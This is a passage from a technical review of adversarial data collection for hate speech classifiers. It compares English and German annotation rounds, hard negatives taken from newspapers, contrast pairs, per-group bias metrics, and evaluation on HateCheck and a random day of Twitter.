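This does not prove that balance alone made the difference, because the same round also introduced contrast pairs and the annotators' prompts. The prompts covered many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, including counter-speech, negation and abuse of individuals, so HateCheck is not a fully independent test of M4. Only 21 entries, or 0.05% of the dataset, were identical to HateCheck sentences apart from capital letters and punctuation.

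Contrast pairs can cause another kind of overlap. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found that the official split of Vidgen and colleagues' data sometimes puts one half of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. They removed every training text linked to a test text, 14.7% of the total, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the rest. It scored a macro F1 of 0.803 on the dataset's own test set and 0.845 on HateCheck, compared with 0.273 and 0.334 on HateCheck when trained on two datasets of real posts. The advantage of Vidgen and colleagues' data on HateCheck therefore does not depend on the leaked pairs.

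The advantage did not extend to real posts. Outside the data from the rounds, the classifier trained on them did well only on HateCheck, and people wrote the sentences in both datasets to probe classifiers. Vidgen and colleagues collected no flagged posts from a live platform, so their experiment cannot show what model-flagged negatives would add. A later German replication examined that question.

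### When further rounds stop helping

The last retraining brought little improvement. Macro F1 on the round 4 test rose from 74.83 with M3 to 75.97 with M4, but scores typically varied by almost a point between training runs. On the round 3 test, M4 did slightly worse than M3.

The team tried up to 200 copies of round 3 in M4's training data but found no better mix than one with a single copy. Adding round 4 did not help either. With one copy of everything, a classifier trained on the starting collection and rounds 1 to 3 scored 73.94 on the round 4 test, compared with 72.93 for one also trained on the round 4 training entries.

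Further rounds can become useful again when they cover a new kind of content. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued the project with three rounds on posts in which emoji carry part of the meaning. Ten annotators wrote 5,912 entries, half hateful and half harmless, again with contrast pairs. The researchers chose the number of copies in each round by giving equal weight to accuracy on the newest round and on all earlier rounds, so that the classifier would stay accurate on the earlier material.

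At first, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' original entries. That share fell by 24 percentage points after one retraining and by one more point after the next. The table shows F1 for the hateful class on both kinds of test and accuracy on a separate set of functional tests for emoji.

| Classifier | F1, emoji entries | F1, text entries | Accuracy, hateful functional tests | Accuracy, harmless functional tests |
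|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 0.490 | 0.847 | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| After one round | 0.769 | 0.837 | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.762 | 0.842 | 87.6% | 84.9% |
| After three rounds | 0.755 | 0.844 | 89.6% | 82.0% |

About 2,000 entries produced nearly all the improvement, with almost no loss on text without emoji. But most of the gain was in recall. After the first round, accuracy rose by more than 13 points on hateful functional tests and by less than 3 on harmless ones, even though the new entries were balanced between hateful and harmless.

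Neutral mentions of a group remained a particular weakness. The classifier still wrongly flagged 55% of statements like "My new manager is [group]" after one round and 57% after two. Annotators had to include an emoji in every entry, so these rounds probably contained few such plain mentions. Equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples are therefore not enough if the harmless ones leave out the texts that the classifier gets wrong.

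### Twenty rounds on another task

The hate speech projects stopped after three or four rounds on the same kind of content. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a passage supports a statement. Researchers had run three rounds on this task for *Adversarial NLI* (2019), and their models became more robust as the new tests became harder.

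Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages, so that a model could improve quickly. They compared three ways of collecting statements, with 550 per round for each. Some crowd workers wrote without a model, some tried to trick a model that never changed, and some tried to trick one that the team retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels.

For the first four rounds, statements written without a model gave the best results. Their results then levelled off, and adversarial statements overtook them. After 20 rounds, training on statements written against a model retrained between rounds led to 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than training on ordinary statements. It also beat training on statements written against an unchanging model, so part of the benefit came from the retraining. It reached 84.4% accuracy, well below the human level of 93.2%.

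Each of these statements cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check. But Wallace and colleagues considered them better value in the long run, since ordinary statements had stopped helping. The benefit did not extend to two outside datasets, on which all three models did about as well as the model they had started from.

For a hate speech team, this suggests that three or four rounds may be too few to judge the method, but also that success on its own annotators' texts may not carry over to other text. The experiment had about 700 training statements per passage, far denser coverage than any team could achieve for everything people post about social groups.

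### Loss of variety

Repeated rounds can also make the examples more alike. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, measured this while collecting counter-speech. They started with 880 pairs of hateful statements and replies from experts at two non-governmental organisations. They trained a language model, GPT-2, on these pairs and used it to generate new ones, which reviewers accepted, corrected or discarded. They then retrained GPT-2 on all the accepted pairs and repeated the process.

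| Loop | Pairs accepted, with or without edits | Repetition rate | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3.75 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 36% | 5.00 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 53% | 5.88 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 61% | 7.96 | 0.738 |

The repetition rate measures how often phrases recur within a loop, and novelty measures how much a loop's wording differs from earlier material. Reviewers accepted more pairs and edited them less as the loops continued, but the pairs that needed no editing tended to be short and stereotyped. By the fourth loop, more than half of all pairs concerned Muslims, while disabled people, Jews and migrants appeared less and less.

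Fanton and colleagues then tried four changes, such as telling GPT-2 which group to write about or giving it material from other datasets. All four lowered the repetition rate to between 5.5 and 6.0 and spread the pairs more evenly across groups. Reviewers edited more than in the fourth loop but accepted slightly more of the pairs.

People writing against a classifier do not necessarily lose variety in this way. In equal-sized samples, Wallace and colleagues counted 25,600 different two-word phrases in statements written against the retrained model and 23,300 in ordinary ones. Their workers earned a bonus for tricking the model, so they could no longer earn it with an idea the model had learned. GPT-2 was trained on examples that reviewers had accepted, which made it more likely to produce similar ones. A team that uses a language model to write negatives in rounds therefore needs to track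 repetition and the number of examples for each group, as well as the share that reviewers accept.

### Work since 2025

Recent language models have changed what people need to contribute in each round. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, studied how to adapt a classifier to a new source of posts. They used three English datasets, training a BERT classifier on one and adapting it to another, for six combinations in all. The procedure had three steps:

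1. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, labelled the new posts, and the researchers kept the labels in which it had at least 85% confidence.
2. They trained the BERT classifier further on those labels.
3. They added human labels 200 at a time. After each batch they returned to the original classifier and retrained it on both kinds of label, using the human label wherever a post had both.

Average AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.861 without any human labels from the new dataset, and to 0.914 with 2,000 of them. The 0.914 is slightly inflated because the researchers used test scores to pick the best variant for each combination. Adding between 200 and 800 human labels was enough to beat the best result without them. Most of the classifiers trained on human labels alone had not matched that result after 2,000 labels.

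The researchers also compared random selection with rules based on uncertainty or on disagreement between the two models. The selection method mattered less than using both kinds of label. However, AUC does not measure how many harmless posts each classifier would flag at a given threshold. The experiment also used existing posts and labels rather than new texts written to trick the classifier.

General-purpose models now do better on Vidgen and colleagues' entries than classifiers trained on them. Paschalides and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a definition of hate speech but no training examples. It reached a macro F1 of 0.897 on the dataset's test set and 0.976 on HateCheck. The DistilBERT classifier trained on data from the rounds reached 0.803 and 0.845.

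GPT-6 Sol did worse on real posts. On comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored 0.682, while DistilBERT reached at least 0.80 after training on comments from the same dataset. On another dataset, from Twitter and Gab, GPT-6 Sol found 78% of the hateful posts, but 36% of its flags were wrong. These figures imply that it flagged about a fifth of the posts labelled not hateful, many of which were offensive. Some of these errors may have occurred because the definition in the prompt differed from the way the original annotators applied theirs. A team can correct for such differences with labelled examples from its own platform.

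## Comparing flagged and hand-written examples: results in German

In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) repeated the method of the English rounds in German. They used a different source of examples in each round, including model-flagged negatives, then compared the sources using the same number of examples from each. Their German Adversarial Hate speech Dataset (GAHD) has 10,996 texts, 42% of them hateful.

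### Four rounds, four sources

The researchers started with gelectra-large, a German language model with about 335 million parameters, and trained it on 5,158 tweets and newspaper comments, a third of them hateful. They recruited seven annotators for 30 hours each and hired two more for the last round. After every round, they retrained the classifier on all the data they had so far.

1. In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would trick the classifier and saw its verdict at once. Some of them quoted hate without showing what the writer thought of it, which caused disagreements about the label, so the researchers asked for a hint of the writer's view from then on.
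2. In round 2, the researchers put Vidgen and colleagues' English entries through Google Translate and ran the classifier on the results. Annotators checked the translations that it got wrong. They also wrote 138 new texts of their own.
3. In round 3, the classifier scored sentences from German newspapers, and annotators reviewed those it flagged.
4. In round 4, the researchers picked earlier texts that the classifier got wrong or was unsure about. Annotators edited them to reverse the label, which produced contrast pairs.

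| Round | Source | Texts | Share hateful | Share that tricked the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free writing | 2,175 | 46% | 41% |
| 2 | Translations | 4,134 | 74% | nearly all |
| 3 | Newspapers | 3,227 | 1.5% | nearly all |
| 4 | Contrast pairs | 1,460 | 39% | 37% |

The translations are mostly hateful because the researchers kept only the classifier's errors, and most of those errors were hate speech it had missed. The newspaper sentences are almost all harmless because newspapers print very little hate speech.

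### From a million sentences to 3,179 negatives

The classifier flagged 8,056 of one million newspaper sentences, or 0.8%. Annotators reviewed 3,227 of the flagged sentences, starting with the highest-scoring. They marked 87 as hate speech, and an expert overturned 40 of those labels. All 40 came from one annotator, mainly for sentences that expressed hate against unprotected groups or reported hate without endorsing it. The final dataset lists 48 of the reviewed sentences as hate speech (although 87 minus 40 is 47) and 3,179 as harmless.

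98.5% of the reviews produced a hard negative, slightly more than the 95% assumed in the earlier worked example. Annotators started with the highest scores, so these negatives were also the classifier's most confident errors.

One of the flagged sentences reported that a conscript had been discharged for insulting a Turkish roommate and saying he would like to see him hurt. It contains an identity term, an insult and a violent wish, but it's a news report. Another was about persuading people to join a better football club, and it is hard to see why the classifier flagged it.

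The expert checked only the sentences that annotators had marked as hate speech, so each negative example was read by only one person. This matters little for newspaper text, because if annotators had missed as many hateful sentences as they found, only about 1.5% of the negatives would be wrong.

The classifier that flagged these sentences had just been trained on the translations, three quarters of which were hateful. This probably made it more likely to flag any mention of a group, and some of the 8,056 flags may be errors that round 2 introduced. A different classifier would probably flag a different set of newspaper sentences.

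### Adding 800 examples from one source

Goldzycher and colleagues drew 800 random texts from one round, added them to the 5,158 starting texts and trained a new classifier. They did this ten times for each round and ten times for a mix of all four, and tested the classifiers on the German version of HateCheck. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the starting texts, followed by the change in accuracy from adding each set of 800.

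| HateCheck test | Starting accuracy | Free writing | Translations | Newspapers | Contrast pairs | Mix of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions of a group | 0.357 | +0.464 | −0.314 | +0.450 | +0.579 | +0.550 |
| Praise of a group | 0.243 | +0.290 | −0.233 | +0.343 | +0.571 | +0.552 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 0.290 | +0.135 | +0.032 | +0.258 | +0.368 | +0.529 |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | 0.615 | +0.092 | −0.062 | −0.015 | +0.015 | +0.262 |
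| Direct threats | 0.936 | −0.079 | +0.057 | −0.271 | −0.379 | −0.071 |
| Implicit insults | 0.745 | −0.034 | +0.234 | −0.310 | −0.303 | +0.034 |
| Whole test suite | 0.768 | +0.028 | +0.012 | −0.021 | +0.013 | +0.098 |

Newspaper negatives raised the share of neutral mentions the classifier got right from 36% to 81%, but lowered the share of direct threats it caught from 94% to 67%. Contrast pairs led to a larger improvement on neutral mentions and a larger decline on threats. With the translations, the classifier wrongly flagged 96% of neutral mentions.

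The newspaper negatives lowered accuracy on the whole suite, but that figure depends mostly on recall because 70% of the German HateCheck texts are hateful. Simple averages over the 18 hateful tests and over the nine harmless ones give approximate rates for each class.

| Texts added | Recall | False positive rate | Recall divided by false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 47% | 1.9 |
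| 800 from free writing | 85% | 28% | 3.0 |
| 800 translations | 98% | 57% | 1.7 |
| 800 from newspapers | 77% | 26% | 3.0 |
| 800 from contrast pairs | 77% | 19% | 4.2 |
| 800 from all four | 87% | 12% | 7.2 |

Precision at a given prevalence depends on the last column, so the newspaper negatives would have raised precision on texts like these. But they cut false positives by only about 1.5 percentage points for each point of recall lost, compared with about 2 points for contrast pairs, 3 for free writing and 9 for the mix.

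### Moving the boundary or reshaping it

A possible explanation for the results in the table is that one-sided data moves the whole decision boundary, which separates the texts a classifier flags from those it doesn't, while mixed data changes the boundary's shape. Nearly all the newspaper sentences are labelled "not hate speech", so the classifier can fit them by giving all similar texts lower scores, including threats. Training on the translations raises scores instead. When the training data includes both, the classifier can't fit it by moving all scores in one direction, so it has to find features that distinguish hateful texts from harmless ones.

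A change in the classifier's threshold could explain much of the evidence. Newspaper negatives lowered accuracy on all 18 hateful tests, and the translations raised it on 16 of them. But the mix improved accuracy on all nine harmless tests and on six of the hateful ones, including implicit insults and slurs, and a threshold change alone could not improve both kinds of test.

The mix also improved results far more than the separate effects of its four sources would predict. A random 800 texts from GAHD contain about 160 from free writing, 300 translations, 235 newspaper sentences and 105 texts from the contrast round. Averaging the four effects in those proportions predicts a gain of 0.006 on the whole suite, but the actual gain was 0.098. On abuse of unprotected groups, no single source gained more than 0.092, while the mix gained 0.262.

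The newspaper negatives probably moved the boundary by teaching the classifier that sentences about social groups are often harmless, so a group's name stopped counting as evidence of hate. A lower overall rate of hate in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Adding 800 newspaper sentences reduced the hateful share only from 33% to 28%. In a well-calibrated classifier, that multiplies the odds of hate by about 0.82, enough to bring a score of 0.55 down to 0.50, and few direct threats are likely to have scored that close to the threshold. Ignoring group names would reduce performance most on texts with little other evidence of hate. With the newspaper negatives, performance fell by 0.310 on implicit insults but only by 0.014 on dehumanising language and 0.021 on very negative descriptions.

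The contrast pairs fit this account less well. They caused the largest drop in accuracy on direct threats, even though 39% of their examples were hateful, a slightly higher share than in the starting data. Accuracy on slurs rose slightly after training on them, which a uniform shift towards "harmless" cannot explain.

One likely reason is that the pairs were incomplete. The original half of most pairs belongs to an earlier round, so a sample from round 4 contains mainly the edited halves. The classifier was therefore trained on many harmless sentences structured like threats, without the threats they came from. In English, Sen and colleagues trained BERT on originals and edits from the same collection, and recall on HateCheck rose along with accuracy on harmless texts. That experiment differed in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. A direct test would compare adding 400 complete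 pairs to the German starting data with adding 800 edited halves.

With the mix of sources, accuracy on hate phrased as a question fell by 0.264, more than with any single source. The overall figures don't show this drop.

### Source, class balance and difficulty

Goldzycher and colleagues report that free writing and contrast pairs had more positive effects than translations and newspaper sentences. The table doesn't establish that hand-written examples work better than flagged ones, because the sources differ in class balance as well as origin. The newspaper set is 1.5% hateful and the translated set 74%, and either imbalance could produce much of the observed effect whatever the texts were about. The translations also began as hand-written English texts, so they don't clearly belong on the "flagged" side of the comparison.

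Difficulty is another confounder. Each round's classifier had misclassified nearly all the translations and newspaper sentences, compared with about two in five of the texts from free writing and contrast pairs.

Class balance cannot explain all of the differences, because three of the sets had almost the same balance. Free writing was 46% hateful, the mix about 42% and the contrast round 39%, but their effects on the whole suite were +0.028, +0.098 and +0.013. Most of the mix's advantage over the other two must come from something else, and variety is the most likely reason. It is still unknown whether newspaper negatives are worse than hand-written ones when both are combined with the same hateful examples.

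An experiment with the existing data could answer that:

1. Choose 340 hateful texts and use the same ones in every training set.
2. Add 460 harmless texts from a single round, so that only the origin of the negatives varies. Every round has enough of them.
3. Repeat the comparison using only texts that the starting classifier gets wrong, to equalise difficulty.
4. Adjust each classifier's threshold until all have the same recall, then compare false positive rates.

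The last step matters because the published results use one threshold per classifier, so we can't tell whether raising the starting classifier's threshold until it caught 77% of the hate would have cut false positives as much as the newspaper negatives did. If so, the operator could have got the same improvement without those negatives. The first two steps have a precedent in the work of Sen and colleagues, who matched both size and label balance when they compared human edits with machine edits.

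Sets of equal size can also take different amounts of work to collect. Schneider and Goldzycher (2024) describe an earlier run, with 1,000 texts per source and five repetitions, in *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, a longer account for the Swiss communications regulator. The results followed a similar pattern. They argue that hand-written texts are more effective per example, but that flagged texts take less work to collect, which can offset or even reverse their disadvantage. Reading a flagged newspaper sentence and rejecting the flag plainly takes less time than inventing a sentence that a classifier mislabels. But they don't report the hours spent per round, so the size of the saving is unknown.

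### Training on the whole dataset

With the 7,701 training texts from all four rounds, the classifier's macro F1 on GAHD's test set rose from 0.623 to 0.822, and its accuracy on HateCheck rose from 0.768 to 0.890.

The first figure probably overstates the improvement. The test texts come from the same four rounds as the training texts, so they share annotators, translation quirks and newspaper style. A classifier that learned only to label newspaper prose as not hateful would improve on more than a quarter of the test set. The researchers also split each round at random, so one text of a contrast pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. HateCheck is a more independent test, and the gain there is still large.

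Training on a tenth of the data produced most of that gain. The mixed set of 800 texts raised accuracy on HateCheck by 0.098, compared with 0.122 for all 7,701. By the same simple averages as before, recall was 87% with the 800 mixed texts and 93% with the full set, but the false positive rate was also higher with the full set, at 16% rather than 12%. The classifier trained on the full set mainly improved by detecting hate speech that training on the smaller set had caused it to miss. For example, accuracy on direct threats returned to its starting level.

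On tweets and newspaper comments from the original datasets, macro F1 dropped slightly after the translations were added to the training data. Schneider and Goldzycher consider this unsurprising, because those test sets have the same sampling biases as the original training data. A classifier that stops treating group names as evidence of hate no longer uses a correlation that helps on those test sets. They add that neither kind of test set represents the posts a classifier would process after launch, so the drop could be harmless or could mean worse performance in actual use.

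### The errors that language models shared

Goldzycher and colleagues also tested several language models and two moderation services on the GAHD test set. GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.809 with instructions alone and 0.833 with five labelled examples in the prompt. The much smaller German classifier was about as good, scoring 0.822 after training on GAHD. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.695 and Perspective 0.610.

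All the language models misclassified the same 30 texts, with and without examples in the prompt. All 30 were harmless, and many were counter-speech or reports of hate crimes. The two moderation services both misclassified 315 texts, two thirds of which came from the translation round. Most of these were instead hateful texts that the services missed, such as those with altered spellings of group names.

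Other work from that period found the same difficulty with quoted hate. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Perspective wrongly flagged more than 20% of counter-speech and GPT-3.5 flagged 11%. GPT-4 misclassified 16% of the statements where it had also confused using harmful language with mentioning it, and under 5% of the rest (these figures combine hate speech and misinformation). *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports much higher error rates on HateCheck's counter-speech that quotes hate: 94% for Llama 3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral. Llama 3 misclassified only 8% of neutral mentions, so quoted hateful phrases caused far more errors than group names did.

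The newer models that Wang and Song tested made this error far less often. Training on the 800 mixed texts also helped a small classifier, raising its accuracy on German counter-speech that quotes hate from 29% to 82%.

### Later evidence from other models and languages

*Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It used GAHD as one of 16 test sets in four languages. It did not compare GAHD's rounds, but it confirmed that GAHD's training texts are useful to another model. BERT scored a macro F1 of 53.2 out of 100 on GAHD after training on seven datasets and 72.9 after training on all 16, which include GAHD's own training texts.

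Their work also provides a separate check on the effect of one-sided data. They had language models label text from web forums and similar pages, then added about 46,000 of these texts to the seven datasets. The German texts were 87% neutral, while 65% of the English ones were hateful or offensive. BERT's score on GAHD fell from 53.2 to 45.7, and its average across the German test sets fell by 3.5 points. In English the average rose by 8.5 points, but most of that came from Davidson and colleagues' tweets, 83% of which count as hateful under the labels used here. The score on those tweets rose from 49.4 to 78.4, while scores on the other English sets changed by less than 4 points either way. The classifier seems to have become more likely to predict hate, the majority label in that one test set, rather than better at recognising it.

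Results with larger language models are less consistent. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on 240,647 web texts with machine labels, over 97% of them neutral. Its macro F1 on GAHD ranged from 69.3 to 75.0, depending on how they combined the labels, compared with 77.7 after training on human-labelled data and 73.5 with no training. They attribute the weaker German results to a decision boundary that shifted towards "neutral". But they set each model's threshold at its own average score, which should cancel much of a uniform shift, so poor labels may be part of the cause.

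Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, scored 61.3 on GAHD after training on the best set of machine labels, which were nearly all negative, compared with 37.8 after training on the human-labelled datasets. Such one-sided data can therefore still help a weak model, at least when the threshold is adjusted to the model's scores.

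## Measuring the gain for each group and on real traffic

The English and German experiments measured gains on datasets where hate speech is common, ranging from 42% of the texts in GAHD to 69% in HateCheck. The same change to a classifier can produce a very different gain on a platform where fewer than one post in a hundred is hateful.

### One improvement, two tests

At the average rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, 700 of every 100,000 posts are hateful. A classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag 560 of those 700, along with 1,986 harmless posts. Suppose a loop cuts the false positive rate to 0.5%, while recall either stays at 80% or drops to 70%.

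| | Before | After, same recall | After, lower recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hateful posts flagged | 560 | 560 | 490 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,986 | 497 | 497 |
| Precision | 22% | 53% | 50% |
| Precision on a balanced test | 97.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Macro F1 on a balanced test | 0.889 | 0.897 | 0.844 |

If recall stays the same, precision on the stream more than doubles. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, precision rises by less than two points and macro F1 by 0.007, a change small enough to be random variation between training runs.

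If recall drops to 70%, macro F1 on the balanced test falls, so a team that relied on that score would reject the retrained classifier. On the platform, that classifier wrongly flags about 1,490 fewer harmless posts and misses 70 more hateful ones, which is about 21 fewer wrong flags for each extra miss. A platform that removes flagged posts automatically might well accept the extra misses, while one that sends flagged posts to moderators might prefer the higher recall.

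Precision on real traffic can be calculated from results on a balanced test, but only if the harmless posts in the test resemble those in the traffic. GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged about a fifth of the posts labelled not hateful in one of Paschalides and colleagues' datasets. At that rate, precision would be below 3% if 0.7% of posts were hateful. But 41% of the posts labelled not hateful were offensive, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic, so precision on real traffic is probably higher. Measuring it requires labelling a random sample of that traffic.

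### A test set that the loop never touches

A team should draw and label its test posts before the first round and use them only for testing. Every version of the classifier is then tested on the same posts, so a change in the results cannot come from a change in the test. If the team also takes hard negatives from these posts, or uses them to set the threshold or choose how many copies of each round's examples to train on, later scores will partly reflect the classifier's fit to those particular posts.

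Near-copies should also stay on the same side of the split. Paschalides and colleagues standardised letter case, spacing and character encoding, grouped any texts that then matched, and kept each group together. The same applies to the two halves of a contrast pair.

Hand-written training and test texts should come from different people, as Vidgen and colleagues arranged for about half of each test set. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that in two of three language-understanding datasets, models did worse on texts by writers who were not in the training data.

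Results also need confidence intervals, because even a test with thousands of posts can contain very few hateful ones. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 133 Bluesky posts, only three of which were hateful. The model flagged two posts and was right about one, which gives a precision of 50% with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 91%.

A team can compare two versions of a classifier with the bootstrap. The team draws a new sample of the same size from the test posts, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in precision between the versions. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. This is better than comparing a separate interval for each version, because both versions score the same posts and much of the sampling error cancels. The interval does not cover variation between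 training runs, so the team should also train each version several times.

### Measuring errors for each group

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that compare posts about one group (the subgroup) with all other posts (the background). Three are versions of AUC, the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. They differ in whether each of the two posts comes from the subgroup or the background. Here are invented scores for eleven posts.

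| Posts | Harmless | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| About gay people | 0.30, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| All others | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

- **Subgroup AUC** takes both posts from the subgroup. The hateful post scores higher in all six possible pairs, so the value is 1.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) pairs hateful background posts with harmless posts about the group. The post at 0.90 outscores all three harmless posts, the one at 0.70 outscores two, and the one at 0.50 outscores one. That is six of nine pairs, or 0.67. A low value warns of false positives.
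- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) pairs harmless background posts with hateful posts about the group. All six pairs are in the right order, so the value is 1. A low value warns of missed hate against the group.

This classifier ranks posts perfectly within each row, but no single threshold separates hateful from harmless posts in both rows. A threshold low enough to catch the hateful post at 0.50 also flags the harmless posts about gay people at 0.60 and 0.75. The AUC for all eleven posts together is 0.90, which barely reflects the problem.

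Suppose retraining lowers the three harmless scores to 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45, which raises BPSN AUC to 1. If the classifier has only learned to score every post about gay people lower, the scores of the hateful ones might fall to 0.30 and 0.60, and BNSP AUC would drop to 0.83. A team running the loop should therefore report both measures for every group.

Borkan and colleagues' other two measures detect score shifts too small to put posts in the wrong order. The negative average equality gap is 0.5 minus the probability that a random harmless background post scores higher than a random harmless post about the group. It is 0 when neither tends to score higher and 0.5 when every harmless post about the group scores above every harmless background post. In the example, it falls from 0.39 to 0.17 after retraining, so some of the shift remains even though BPSN AUC is perfect. The positive average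 equality gap is the same measure for hateful posts.

The researchers applied these measures to the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier and to a later version trained with extra harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues had proposed. On template sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". But the negative gap for "gay" barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47, so harmless sentences with the word still scored well above other harmless sentences.

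They also tested both versions on real comments. People had labelled 1.8 million comments for toxicity and 450,000 of those for the groups discussed. Human labellers can catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the later version did better for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. When longer comments were included, the two versions differed much less. Most of the added examples were short, so these results suggest that they helped mainly with the groups and comment lengths they covered.

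AUC does not depend on how common toxic posts are, so it is fair for comparing groups whose posts differ in how often they are toxic. In these comments, 28% of those about gay people were toxic, compared with 8% overall. But because AUC does not reflect prevalence, it cannot show what share of a platform's flags are right.

F1 has the opposite problem because it depends on the share of posts that are hateful. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues report F1 for each group and an "equity gap" between the best and worst groups. This comparison works on a dataset with nearly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each group. On live traffic, a difference in the share of hateful posts could create a gap by itself. If a classifier had the same 80% recall and 2% false positive rate for two groups, its F1 would be 0.88 for the first if half the posts about that group were hateful, and 0.42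 for the second if 1% were.

### What HateCheck can rule out

To build HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. From the interviews and earlier research, they listed 59 abilities a classifier should have. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose correct label was clear. Of these, 18 concern hateful content and 11 concern harmless content that resembles it.

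The team wrote most of the texts as templates and filled in the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed the text and all others from the same template, leaving 3,728 texts. The same set of templates produced 421 texts for each group, so differences in accuracy between groups on these texts cannot come from the wording around the name.

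However, HateCheck has only 45 harmless mentions of each group, 18 neutral and 27 positive. Even if these were a random sample of such sentences, a classifier that got all of them right could still have a true error rate of about 6%, three times the overall false positive rate of the example classifier. HateCheck also leaves out many groups, including Jewish people, and any text that needs context or combines several groups.

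Röttger and colleagues therefore describe HateCheck's value as "negative predictive power". Failing the counter-speech test shows that a classifier has a problem with counter-speech, but passing shows only that it can handle sentences like those in the test, which average nine words. Selecting clear cases also removed a large part of the real task. Annotator agreement was 0.93 on HateCheck, compared with 0.50 on the tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

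*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests in each of nine languages and 25 in Mandarin, but none for reclaimed slurs, because many of the languages have no direct equivalent. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a classifier wrongly flags reclaimed slurs as hateful, which is one of the most persistent kinds of false positive.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers write training examples resembling the HateCheck tests their model fails. A team that does this needs a different test afterwards, since the classifier may score higher on HateCheck only because it has learned HateCheck's style.

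### HateDay: a random day of Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay to test hate speech classifiers on ordinary posts. They randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

Their measure was average precision. Posts are ranked by score, highest first, and each hateful post is given the share of hateful posts among those ranked at or above it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If the hateful posts are at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and average precision is 60%.

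Across models, languages and countries, mean average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. Prevalence accounts for some of this difference, because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to prevalence, which is about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The 9.4% is therefore still far better than chance. The comparison shows that benchmark scores are a poor guide to precision on a platform, though not that classifiers rank random tweets worse in every sense. Even the best classifier for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%. Tonneau and colleagues had found a similar drop in their earlier sample of Nigerian tweets.

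HateDay included classifiers trained on data from both the English and the German rounds. The table gives average precision with 95% intervals for the random tweets.

| Classifier | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English, trained on Vidgen and colleagues' rounds | 98.7% | 4.2% ± 2.2 |
| English, Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| German, trained on GAHD | 97.2% | 19.3% ± 5.0 |
| German, Perspective | 96.0% | 18.8% ± 4.4 |
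| German, next best open model | 82.1% | 8.5% ± 2.6 |

The classifier from the English rounds was the best of six on HateCheck but fourth on random English tweets. The German classifier did about as well as Perspective and more than twice as well as any other open German model. Neither result isolates the effect of the rounds, because the researchers did not test the classifiers as they were before the rounds. HateDay also counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, while Vidgen and colleagues defined hate by characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion and gender, so their classifier was unlikely to rank political hate highly.

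A loop that collected only neutral mentions of groups would leave many of the errors uncorrected. Offensive but not hateful tweets filled about a third of the top 50 places, and in every sample they were at least 2.5 times as common as hateful ones. The neutral tweets near the top often quoted hate, differed from a hateful statement by a few letters, or were replies that made no sense without the original tweet. Insults that don't target a protected group should therefore make up a large share of the negatives, at least on a platform like Twitter.

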